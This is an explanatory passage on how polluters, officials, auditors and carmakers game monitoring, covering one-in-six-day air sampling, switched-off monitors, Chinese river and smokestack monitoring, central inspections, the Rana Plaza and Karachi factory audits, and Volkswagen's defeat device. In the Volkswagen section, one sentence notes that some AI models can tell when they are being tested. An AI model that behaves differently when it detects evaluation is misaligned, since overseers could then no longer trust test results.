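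In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether the air was cleaner on monitored days. The study covers 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. A NASA satellite passed overhead at about 10:30 every morning, and its instruments estimated the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight the particles blocked.

The public calendar makes this a good natural experiment because it sorts days into sampled and unsampled groups almost at random, outside the researcher's control. The EPA set the dates months ahead, without knowing what the air would be like. Weather has no six-day cycle. Factories and traffic follow a seven-day week, but the sampling day falls on each day of the week exactly once every 42 days, so weekly patterns can't explain a difference between the groups. If the air is cleaner every sixth day, hardly anything other than the monitoring could explain it.

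The air was 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level over the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth. Zou made the same comparison in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the monitoring schedule and found no gap.

| Stations | Gap between unmonitored and monitored days |
|---|---|
| Sampling one day in six | 1.6% |
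| Sampling one day in three | Under 0.3%, possibly zero |
| Sampling every day | None detected |
| Toxic pollutants without a legal limit, mostly one day in six | None detected |
| One-in-six stations that later closed, while still open | 2.1% |
| The same places after the station closed | None detected |

After a station closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting their emissions on sampling days without making up for it later, so the gaming gave people slightly cleaner air one day in six. The harm was that the official record understated pollution. The limit for fine particles was then an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre over three years. If the percentage difference measured by satellite also holds at ground level, a county with 15.2 on ordinary days would record just under 15 on sampling days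 and pass.

A gap of 1.6 per cent matters only to counties very close to the limit, but the gap was much larger in those counties. It exceeded 7 per cent when a county's fine particles had been above 15 micrograms in the previous month, and there was no gap when the level had been far lower. If it lasted, a gap of 7 per cent could make a county with a true level of 16 micrograms appear to meet the standard. Counties that fail the standard face stricter permits for new factories and more frequent inspections, and may lose federal money for roads.

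### Who cleaned the air

Factories are unlikely to have organised this by themselves, because a county may have dozens of polluters and they rarely know the previous month's readings. Local governments know the readings and share the consequences of failing. Zou therefore looked at "Action Days", on which local agencies warn of bad air and ask people to drive less and save energy. A warning was 10 per cent more likely to begin on a sampling day than on another day. About 100 of the 6,232 warnings between 2004 and 2013 seem to have been timed to the sampling schedule.

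The warnings explain almost none of the gap. The extra warnings fell on about one sampling day in a thousand, so even if each had removed a tenth of the particles, the average would have changed by only about 0.01 per cent. They are more useful as evidence that some officials considered the sampling schedule. Those officials may also have asked factories to cut back, but Zou has no direct record of such requests.

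Consistent with this idea, large gaps were more common in counties where wood-product manufacturers employed many people. These plants use only about 60 per cent of their capacity on average, so they can easily skip a day and still meet their orders. Coal power stations often run around the clock and would lose much more by stopping.

A random calendar was the remedy for the street markets in Chile, but it might not prevent gaming of air monitors, because technicians need notice to change the filters and a local government that knows the dates could pass them on. Sampling every third day appears to remove most of the gap, although Zou still found some gaming at such stations when they were far from a daily monitor. Continuous monitors would leave no unmonitored days, but at the rate they were replacing the older kind, Zou expected the changeover for fine particles to last until 2035.

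### Monitors that stop on bad days

Local governments often run the monitors that determine whether they comply, and a continuous monitor measures pollution only while it is running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They inferred these expectations from pollution alerts, which governments base on their own forecasts. If a monitor is missing more readings on alert days than on other days, somebody may have switched it off deliberately.

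In a study published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026, researchers first examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that people suspected officials had shut down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. The monitor took 33 per cent fewer samples on pollution-alert days. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

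Missing a few high-pollution days can lower a city's recorded average even if every reading is correct. Suppose a hypothetical city has 30 alert days a year with 40 micrograms of particles, and 335 ordinary days with 10. The true average is about 12.5. If the monitor misses ten of the alert days, the recorded average falls to 11.7.

Monitors may also break down more often in hot or smoky weather, which would produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. But technical faults should not be concentrated in 14 areas unless those areas share a type of monitor or an unusual climate. The pattern is a good reason to investigate an agency but does not prove that it cheated. Mu and colleagues suggest estimating the missing readings, for example from satellite data. An agency would gain little by switching off a monitor if it expected the EPA to fill the gap with a realistic figure.

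### Firms on either side of a water monitor

China's central government writes environmental rules and leaves most enforcement to local officials. In the 1990s, it set up stations to monitor water in the country's main rivers, choosing the sites for scientific reasons such as the depth and speed of the water. In 2003, it began using the readings to help decide which local officials to promote. But a river carries pollution only downstream, so a station cannot detect discharges from a factory just below it. Much of that pollution has usually dispersed by the time the water reaches another station.

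He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 water-quality monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. Polluting firms just upstream discharged over 57 per cent less chemical oxygen demand (COD), the study's main measure of pollution, which is the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in the water. They were also at least 24 per cent less productive, producing less from the same labour, equipment and materials, because they had to spend heavily on treating their waste.

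Several other results suggest that officials caused the difference by enforcing the rules more strictly upstream:

- It appeared only after 2003.
- Firms in non-polluting industries had no such difference in productivity.
- It was concentrated in cities whose leaders could still hope for promotion.
- It affected only firms within a few kilometres of the station.
- Upstream firms paid more in pollution fees even though they discharged less.

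The emissions figures come from a survey that firms fill in themselves, but it is nearly as good as an independent measurement. Chinese law forbids officials to use this survey to punish a firm, and government auditors check some of the answers at random.

Upstream firms did cut their pollution, and the comparison does not show that downstream firms became dirtier. Industrial discharges of COD across the country also began to fall after 2003. But readings taken just below the firms that officials watch most closely will overstate how much the whole river has improved. The approach is also expensive. Removing the last tonne of waste from a factory usually costs more than removing the first, so it would be cheaper to require smaller cuts from all firms than large cuts from a few.

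He and colleagues found a particularly large difference in productivity at automated stations, where officials had less chance to alter the data. At the manual stations, some officials had probably changed the readings instead of cleaning the water. Automation made the readings more reliable, but it also gave officials a stronger reason to focus on the firms just upstream of the stations.

### Pollutants without a target

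China's central government plans for 2001–2005 and 2006–2010 each called for a 10 per cent cut in chemical oxygen demand (COD). Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) point out in *The consequences of spatially differentiated water pollution regulation in China* that this gave officials weak incentives to reduce more harmful pollutants that had no such target, including petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol.

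Under the multitask model, the target could have done good or harm. A firm that closed a dirty production line would have reduced all its pollutants, while one that neglected its mercury filters to pay for COD treatment would have made the water more dangerous. Because the model allows both outcomes, a researcher would need measurements of lead and mercury from before and after the target to tell which occurred.

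Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2018) found that regulation was stricter in downstream cities, and that upstream cities attracted more water-polluting activity as a result. This exposed more of the river, and more poor residents, to pollution. He and colleagues found stricter enforcement for firms just upstream of a monitor, but they compared neighbouring firms within a few kilometres of a station, whereas Chen and colleagues compared whole cities along a river.

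### Smokestack monitors and satellites

China has also required many large polluters to install automatic smokestack monitors, which upload hourly readings to a public website. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked these readings against satellite data. They studied a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas from burning coal. Existing power plants had to meet the new limit by July 2014. In most places it fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. In "key regions", which were more polluted and densely populated, it fell to 50.

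Because a satellite cannot separate the smoke of neighbouring plants, the researchers used 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives the changes after the deadline.

| Region | New limit | Change recorded in smokestacks | Change recorded by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −33% | −21% |
| Key regions | 50 | −51% | No clear change |

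(These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, which overstates large falls. On an ordinary scale, the 51 per cent is a fall of about 40 per cent.)

Outside the key regions, satellite readings matched much of the reported improvement. Among the most isolated plants there, smokestack monitors and the satellite both recorded a fall of about 27 per cent. In the key regions, plants reported the largest cuts, but the satellite recorded none. If the two sources had agreed as well there as elsewhere, the satellite should have recorded a fall of about 33 per cent, but its margin of error allows a fall of only up to about 19 per cent. The smokestack figure is also imprecise, and only about a fifth of the monthly readings came from key regions, so a few unusual plants could have affected the result.

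Karplus and colleagues found no sign that increased emissions from other factories nearby had hidden a real improvement, though their evidence came from the same kind of smokestack monitor. It remains plausible that managers falsified or left out readings, or that they moved production to unmonitored boilers in the same plant. Plants in key regions also reported much better compliance after data gaps, averaging 19 days, that they had attributed to malfunctioning pollution controls. Elsewhere, readings changed little after such gaps.

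The penalty for false data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not get emissions down to 50 milligrams had a reason to cheat. Even so, many plants openly reported violations. After the deadline, the share of hourly readings in key regions that met the limit in force fell from about 100 per cent to about half. Karplus and colleagues recommend heavier penalties for false data and monitors on every boiler. They also recommend giving plants more time to meet a strict limit, because a plant that can comply has less reason to falsify its data.

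Satellites also have gaps in coverage. The satellite Zou used passes over at the same time each morning, and Zou cites research in which polluters emitted more after sunset. If a regulator began to fine factories based on the morning reading, the factories could time their emissions to avoid it, and the satellite would no longer provide an independent measurement.

### A month of central inspections

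China's central government also sent its own inspectors to all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland between December 2015 and late 2017. They went in five rounds and stayed about a month in each region. The teams inspected firms without notice, took complaints from the public and examined how well city officials enforced the rules. They punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Provincial governments learned the details of a visit at most six weeks beforehand.

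Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, measured the effect of inspections on sulphur dioxide around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. They used the public air monitor nearest to each plant, so a manager could not improve the figures by tampering with the smokestack reading. They compared plants in cities under inspection with plants in other cities over the same weeks.

This working paper reports that sulphur dioxide was 25 to 27 per cent lower during an inspection and back at its old level 24 to 36 weeks later. In the final version, concentrations were 25 to 52 per cent lower than in cities the inspectors had not yet reached, and they reverted by 54 to 62 per cent after the inspectors left. If the reversion figures are shares of the original fall, about 40 per cent of the improvement remained, and the working paper's conclusion that nothing lasted was too strong.

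Plants could reverse most of what they did, unlike truckers who had fitted new brakes. About 80 per cent already had a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. By one estimate, running one costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so a manager could save money by leaving it off until the inspectors came. Sulphur dioxide is invisible, so people living nearby would not see when the scrubber stopped.

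Some plants also produced less electricity during the inspections. Karplus and Wu estimated output from emissions of nitrogen oxides, another product of burning coal, at plants that had no equipment to remove them. These emissions fell by 3 to 7 per cent during inspections and then stayed 3 to 6 per cent above normal for nearly six months. The plants had annual production schedules to meet and had probably postponed some generation. Since output fell much less than sulphur dioxide did, most of the drop in sulphur dioxide must have come from running the scrubbers.

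The return of the pollution after the inspection also suggests that plants had polluted because managers had too little reason to cut emissions, not because they did not know how. Karplus and Wu (2019) reasoned that if managers and local officials had only lacked knowledge, what they learned during the inspection should have kept pollution down. Public complaints did not fix the weak incentives. People were no more likely to report the dirtier plants, and the plants they did report cut their emissions more during the inspection but returned to their old levels faster.

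### Plants that outrank the city

Ownership made little difference while the central inspectors were present. After they left, the city's environmental bureau again handled enforcement, but some state-owned plants answered to a provincial or national authority that outranked the city. In the working paper, sulphur dioxide rose faster around these plants than around others in roughly the first three months. The final version also reports a faster rise at plants answering to the central government than at those answering to local government.

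Karplus and Wu think managers of the higher-ranking plants were confident that a city could not punish them. Managers of locally controlled plants may have waited to see whether the city would become stricter. Higher-ranking plants also tend to be larger, but size alone did not explain the difference.

The quick return of pollution was clearest at higher-ranking plants that had scrubbers. Pollution around similar plants without scrubbers stayed low for longer. Officials may have assumed that plants with scrubbers were clean and not checked whether the scrubbers were running. Plants with scrubbers could also sell their electricity at a higher price, and Karplus and Wu could not tell whether anybody verified that the equipment was on.

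### Repeated inspections

During the first round, plants did not know whether the inspectors would return. The government announced only at the end of 2017 that it would repeat the inspections every few years. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, argue that repetition changes how firms behave between visits, because they never know when the next one will come. Before the inspections began, firms that contributed more to a city's industrial output violated emissions standards more often than other firms, presumably because local officials protected them. After the inspections began, this difference disappeared, even when no inspection was under way.

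This is evidence of a lasting effect on the difference between important and less important firms, rather than on total pollution. Shen and colleagues also assume that smokestack monitors gave the ministry nearly complete information about emissions. The satellite comparison gives reason to doubt this, at least for power plants in key regions. Their result is still compatible with the return of pollution around coal plants, because a plant can switch its scrubber on during an inspection, emit more afterwards and remain within the legal limit throughout.

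Citywide studies of air quality disagree about which pollutants fell. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the benefits of the first round of inspections persisted after the inspectors left, mainly for coarser particles and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports a fall in particles and carbon monoxide but no significant change in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. The pollutants that fell were in line with those the central government used to assess local officials, so officials may again have concentrated on what they were assessed on. City averages include pollution from traffic and many other sources, so they could easily miss a change around a few power plants.

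Repeating inspections may also weaken their threat. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu examined a follow-up round about two years after the first and found a smaller effect. Wu attributes this to plants having learned how serious the campaign was. If the first round was partly a bluff, as criminologists believe police crackdowns are, a second would be less convincing.

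Automatic monitors can also help maintain pressure on plants, because the ministry can follow the readings after its inspectors leave. They can make it harder for local officials to hide pollution too, a problem in China that Zou notes, citing a 2020 study by Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu. But the ministry already had automatic air readings during the first round of inspections, and pollution around the coal plants still rose again. Accurate readings do not deter a plant if nobody acts on them. Sulphur dioxide fell gradually between 2015 and 2018, but Karplus and Wu attribute this to tighter emissions standards and find no sign that the inspections contributed.

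The government has since begun to inspect some of the companies that outrank city officials. In 2019, the second full round of inspections included two large companies owned by the central government. Another round began in May 2025 and covered four regions and three state-owned power groups, including China Huaneng (Trivium China, *MEE launches new round of environmental inspections*, 2025). Wu's thesis suggests that direct attention from the central government may make improvements at such companies last longer. Satellite readings around their more isolated plants for a year after the inspectors leave would be a good way to test this.

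## Safety audits of garment factories before and after Rana Plaza

Private firms carry out *social audits* of many of the factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that sew clothes for foreign shops, checking each factory against a code of conduct written by a buyer or an industry body. A fire in Karachi in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka in 2013 killed nearly 1,400 people, many of them in factories that such firms had recently audited. In Karachi, the auditors approved a factory despite dangers they were supposed to check for, while at Rana Plaza nobody had asked them to check whether the building could support the factories inside it.

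### How a social audit works

*Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) traces the codes to the late 1990s, when campaigners and journalists were exposing sweatshops that supplied large companies. They are backed mainly by the threat that a buyer will cancel its orders.

*More for show than safety*, by the European human rights group ECCHR, describes the audit procedure of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a platform for companies that buy from abroad. The factory first fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. Auditors then hold an opening meeting, walk around the site, interview managers and workers, and read the files. Their report is valid for three years and goes into a database that other members can consult. If the auditors find failures, the factory has to correct them before a further visit. Either the factory or one of its customers hires the auditor, which creates the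 conflict of interest that the first Gujarat trial tried to remove.

Another common standard, SA8000, involves more organisations. The non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) writes the standard, and a related body, SAAS, accredits the firms that issue certificates. Those firms inspect the factories or hire others to do it.

### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was built in 2006 on a former pond, with six floors for shops and offices. It was too weak for the weight and vibration of industrial machines and generators. The owner later added two floors, and a ninth was nearly finished when the building collapsed on 24 April 2013.

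Auditors had visited at least two of the garment businesses in Rana Plaza before it collapsed, but their audits did not cover the building's structure. Bureau Veritas audited New Wave, a pair of related companies, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw in February 2011 and again in 2012. It audited them against Loblaw's supplier code, its own industry code, Bangladeshi labour and safety law, and international labour standards. In June 2012, an Indian affiliate of the German firm TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel for a BSCI member. New Wave Style, one of the New Wave companies, had also had a BSCI audit, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *BSCI 10th Anniversary Shame over Rana Plaza*.

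Loblaw chose a basic audit from Bureau Veritas over one that included structural integrity. Doorey, drawing on court documents, reports that the basic audit cost $1,200, which the factory paid, and that including structural integrity would have cost $2,000 more. If one audit had covered both New Wave companies, the addition would have cost little more than a dollar for each of their 1,619 workers at Rana Plaza.

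Even so, the basic audits found some warning signs. Both times, New Wave could not produce its factory licence, and the auditors gave this their second-highest risk rating. In 2011, they also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and photographed floors that jutted out over the original building. They reported 30 violations in all, and neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on the repairs. Loblaw's orders made up about half of New Wave's work, so Loblaw had more influence than most buyers have over a supplier. Loblaw replaced Bureau Veritas with Intertek in January 2013, and Intertek's first audit of New Wave was due on the day the building fell.

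The audits covered the missing licence, and anyone who asked why the factory lacked one might have learned that the building had no permission to house factories. New Wave does not seem to have needed to hide much, since the violations that auditors found had no consequences.

Building collapse was a known hazard before Rana Plaza. The Spectrum sweater factory collapsed in 2005, killing about 65 people, and another building collapsed in Dhaka the next year, killing 22. Unions and campaigners then pressed for structural inspections, especially of factories in multi-storey buildings. Companies buying from Bangladesh therefore could not claim that they left structural safety out of their audits because they were unaware of the risk.

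A structural survey in 2011 or 2012 might have closed the building. By the last day, people knew of the danger, and the workers needed a way to refuse to go in, which no inspection report could give them. War on Want's *Bangladesh building collapse* (2013) reports that inspectors found cracks on 23 April and that the shops and bank on the lower floors closed immediately. The owner announced that engineers had approved the building, and New Wave's managers ordered their staff back to work. The next morning the power failed, and diesel generators on the upper floors shook the building until it collapsed.

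### A certificate in Karachi

The fire at the Ali Enterprises factory on 11 September 2012 killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian firm, had given the factory an SA8000 certificate. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* reports that RINA never visited. It had subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, a company that SAAS had not accredited, which carried them out in June and July. The two inspectors' task included fire safety, since *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that they found the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety.

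A federal inquiry found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Grids covered the windows, and an illegal wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors. One worker, quoted by Clean Clothes Campaign, said that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came.

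RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied when it was audited and that conditions changed over the next two months. It cites photographs taken after the fire. As the table shows, this defence is more plausible for some defects than for others. The Las Vegas restaurant study separated quick fixes from slow repairs for the same reason.

| Defect | Within the audit's scope? | Could managers have hidden it for a visit? |
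|---|---|---|
| Karachi: no extinguishers | Yes | Yes, within an hour |
| Karachi: locked exits | Yes | Yes, by unlocking them |
| Karachi: no fire alarms | Yes | Only by fitting alarms and later removing them |
| Karachi: wooden mezzanine | Yes, as a fire hazard | No, unless they built it after the audit |
| Rana Plaza: no factory licence | Yes | They did not, and the auditors reported it |
| Rana Plaza: weak structure | No | Not the extra floors, which were in plain view |

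Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the Karachi building during the fire, but the factory had registered only 268 with the social security office. An auditor who compared a headcount with the registrations would have noticed the gap, unless managers had sent most of the workers home.

Dated photographs from the audit could settle much of this dispute, but RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons. Survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian government's contact point for the OECD guidelines on business conduct, and both sides joined a mediation in 2019. According to the OECD, RINA refused to sign the resulting terms. The Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020) records that RINA also refused to let the contact point publish the conciliator's report. The contact point recommended a humanitarian gesture to the families, without admission of liability,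 and better checks in high-risk countries. SAAS had already tightened the standard's fire safety rules, and SAI and SAAS had barred certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan.

### What a certificate promises

The dispute over the Rana Plaza audit is about what the auditors were supposed to check, rather than whether they did their job, as in Karachi. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) argues that its audit did not cover construction defects and that social auditors, who deal with labour rights, the organisation of work and working conditions, have no expertise in structural analysis. According to the firm, the German contact point agreed in 2018 that nothing in the audit had contributed to the collapse or was directly linked to it.

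Canadian courts took a similar view when victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas. An Ontario judge dismissed the case in 2017. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the province's Court of Appeal agreed that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty to check the structure because it had never undertaken to do so. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in 2019.

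Critics reply that other people take an audit as a general assurance. Clean Clothes Campaign argues that BSCI, by approving two factories in Rana Plaza, misled buyers, the government, workers and consumers into thinking the factories met adequate standards. After the fire at Ali Enterprises, the owners' lawyer cited the factory's SA8000 certificate as proof that it had met international standards. SAAS (2026) takes a much narrower view of the standard, stating in a notice on accreditation that SA8000 "is not a legal compliance audit", so a criminal investigation does not automatically suspend a factory's certificate.

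The auditors are right that a specialist in working hours cannot judge a concrete column, but for the same reason the specialist should not offer an opinion on one. ECCHR points out that TÜV Rheinland's report described the building's construction quality as good, and readers would reasonably have assumed that someone had inspected the structure.

The critics' argument is stronger for the workers than for Loblaw, which had chosen the basic audit and could have known from the contract what it left out. Its chairman, Galen Weston, told shareholders after the collapse that the company's audits did not cover structural integrity and that workers had been exposed to "unacceptable risk". The workers could not have learned of this omission from the audits, because nearly all social audit reports stay confidential, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. A plain list of what the auditor did not examine,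 posted at the factory gate in the workers' language, would have cost almost nothing.

BSCI responded to the collapse by adding building safety to its questionnaire. Unless it also sends engineers, this could make the problem worse, because a ticked box about columns gives more false reassurance than leaving the question out. The German Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Final Statement of the German National Contact Point* (2018) suggests that the parties discuss whether audits should include structural analysis and whether buyers should pay for the audits instead of factory owners.

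### Engineers and binding promises

Before Rana Plaza collapsed, only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed an agreement on fire and building safety in Bangladesh. The agreement needed at least four more large buyers to take effect, but no others signed, even after a fire killed 112 people at the Tazreen factory in November 2012. Within weeks of the collapse, unions and brands agreed on a stronger version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, including Loblaw.

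Under the Accord, engineers inspected factories' structure, fire safety and electrical wiring. The Accord published their reports along with a repair plan and deadlines for each factory, so workers and rival buyers could see what was wrong. Brands had to pay for the inspections, make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke these promises. The Accord also recognised workers' right to refuse unsafe work. At Rana Plaza, managers had ordered workers into the building on the morning it collapsed, even though cracks had appeared the day before.

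The Accord reported that its engineers had inspected 1,106 factories by October 2014 and found more than 80,000 hazards, over 70 per factory. When the first agreement ended in 2018, the factories had repaired about 85 per cent of the problems found in the first inspections. A missing sign and a failing column each count as one problem, so the unrepaired 15 per cent could include a large share of the danger. The most expensive repairs, such as sprinklers and stronger columns, are also likely to be made last.

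These figures cover only what the engineers checked. Deaths would be a better measure, but collapses are too rare to show quickly whether the programme works. Bangladesh had three major garment factory collapses from 2005 to 2013. If they happened at random at that rate, the chance of five years without one would be about one in five.

The Accord's programme did not cover boilers until one exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017. The Accord then began a pilot to cover them, because neither national inspectors nor social auditors were doing so adequately, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*.

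Bangladesh's High Court told the programme to end its activities on 30 November 2018, and by the following April the Supreme Court had postponed its decision on the matter eight times (Wright, 2019, *Rana Plaza six years on*). In 2020, the inspections passed to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a new Bangladeshi body that factory owners run with brands and unions. This arrangement may make owners more willing to accept repairs, but it also gives them influence over inspections of their own factories. The brands' binding promises are now in the International Accord, which now also covers Pakistan. They signed it in 2021 and renewed it in 2023.

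### Wages, hours and subcontractors

The Accord did not regulate wages or working hours, so a factory that had to pay for fire doors and stronger columns might have saved money on labor.

Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used national labour surveys to compare changes for garment workers with changes for other workers, and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved. This is evidence against a general decline in the conditions that inspections did not check, but the Accord was only one of several causes. The government raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77 per cent at the end of 2013, and foreign buyers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. A rise in pay after 2013 is therefore weak evidence of how building inspections affect wages.

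Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of one intervention. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees that include workers. For nearly a year, 29 foreign buyers from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme to the Accord, enforced this rule in a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories. Compliance rose, and objective measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no reduction in wages, employment or productivity, so there was no sign that the factories had neglected something else in order to comply.

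The gains were largest in well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction, perhaps because one overworked manager had to run the committee on top of other duties. But a committee costs much less than a sprinkler system, so the experiment cannot show whether paying for large repairs held down wages.

Subcontractors are harder to study. The Accord inspected factories that its brands had named as suppliers, so it did not cover workshops that took overflow orders without a brand's knowledge. Social audits generally leave out subcontractors too, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. Researchers disagree about how much this mattered in the earlier disasters. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights disputes the claim that they all happened in factories that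 major brands knew and had repeatedly audited. It cites a mix of direct and subcontracted work, and notes that Benetton at first denied any connection with New Wave Style. Loblaw, however, knew about New Wave and had approved it.

Buyers' reluctance to subcontract suggests that they moved orders from hidden workshops to inspected factories after 2013. If so, some workers became safer by moving with the orders, even without any repairs. Those who stayed in the workshops may have seen no change, or lost work to the larger factories. To find out, researchers would have to interview workers at home and ask where they sew, because lists of approved suppliers leave out the hidden workshops.

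## Laboratory tests of diesel cars and building cladding

Factory auditors visit the building where people work, but regulators approve most cars and many building materials by testing a specimen in a laboratory and then letting the maker sell thousands more. The test result can mislead if the product behaves differently outside the laboratory, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, or if the specimen differs from what people buy and install, as happened with materials used on Grenfell Tower in London.

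### How a car can recognise a test

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver matches a speed prescribed for each second. Europe's old test lasted about 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and took place at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius. Laboratories keep these conditions fixed so that they can repeat a result and compare one car with another. Otherwise, the maker of a car that failed could blame traffic or hills.

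A fixed test is also easy to recognise. Hardly anybody reproduces those 20 minutes of driving on a real road, and a driver on rollers has no reason to turn the steering wheel. The engine's computer already measures speed and temperature to control the fuel, so it can recognise the test without extra equipment. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested.

In a September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using this kind of test recognition in about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The cars' software compared steering, speed and other readings with the pattern of the official test and ran the pollution controls fully when they matched. On the road it ran the controls less, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Running the controls fully on the road would have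 cost owners more in fuel, fluid refills or worn parts.

### Measurements on the road

A study with another purpose led to the discovery of the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits, so it paid West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust. Thompson and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

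On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW X5 generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly route. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

The BMW's road results made it unlikely that the instruments or American roads were to blame, and the laboratory results showed that the Volkswagens could run cleanly. The Jetta and the Passat used different systems to remove nitrogen oxides, so a broken part was unlikely to explain the high emissions from both. Thompson and colleagues did not know the cause or accuse anybody of cheating.

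Volkswagen took another 16 months to explain the gap that the road tests had exposed. It first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat the tests only after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

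Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, Barrett and colleagues (2015) used a model of how pollution spreads and affects health to estimate that the excess pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 150.

In 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud, but their appeals are pending. dpa-AFX's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that a fifth trial, of seven former executives and employees, has opened there, with hearings scheduled until December 2028.

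### Europe's on-road test

Other makers' diesels, like Volkswagen's, emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT's *Road Tested* (2017) combined measurements of 541 European diesel models. On the road, cars approved under the Euro 5 standard emitted on average 4.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and those approved under the stricter Euro 6 standard emitted 4.5 times the limit. Because the limit fell from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, the stricter standard still reduced road emissions from about 740 to 360 milligrams per kilometre, even though they rose as a multiple of the limit.

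From September 2017, the European Union also required new models to pass a test on public roads, and two years later extended the rule to all new cars. Portable instruments measure the car's emissions while it is driven for 90 to 120 minutes through a town, on country roads and on a motorway. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for measurement error. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times and then to 1.1.

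A car can't easily recognise a road test by matching it to a stored pattern, because the trip varies. More importantly, recognising the test would be less useful, because its conditions cover much of ordinary driving. A maker who cut emissions only under those conditions would still have to cut them on most journeys.

Roadside instruments independently measure the exhaust of passing cars, without the maker or driver preparing for the test. The TRUE initiative, a partnership that includes the ICCT, has used them in several European cities and found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road-test rules than from earlier Euro 6 diesels. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although part of the difference may be because newer cars have less wear. The older diesels will also stay on the road for years.

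The road test also has gaps. Its rules set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a very cold morning may fall outside them. The campaign group Transport & Environment commissioned tests of two new diesels for *New diesels, new problems* (2020). When the cars' filters burned off accumulated soot, particle emissions rose to as much as 1,000 times the normal level. The legal particle limit did not apply to official tests in which this cleaning took place. Tests of two cars cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that a road test can still leave out an important source of pollution.

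### Lawful tuning to the fuel test

Carmakers also improved their results without breaking any rule. To prepare a car for the old European test, they could inflate the tyres hard, tape over gaps in the bodywork and choose the lightest version of the model. These methods worked without any system in the car to detect the test. Makers could then declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

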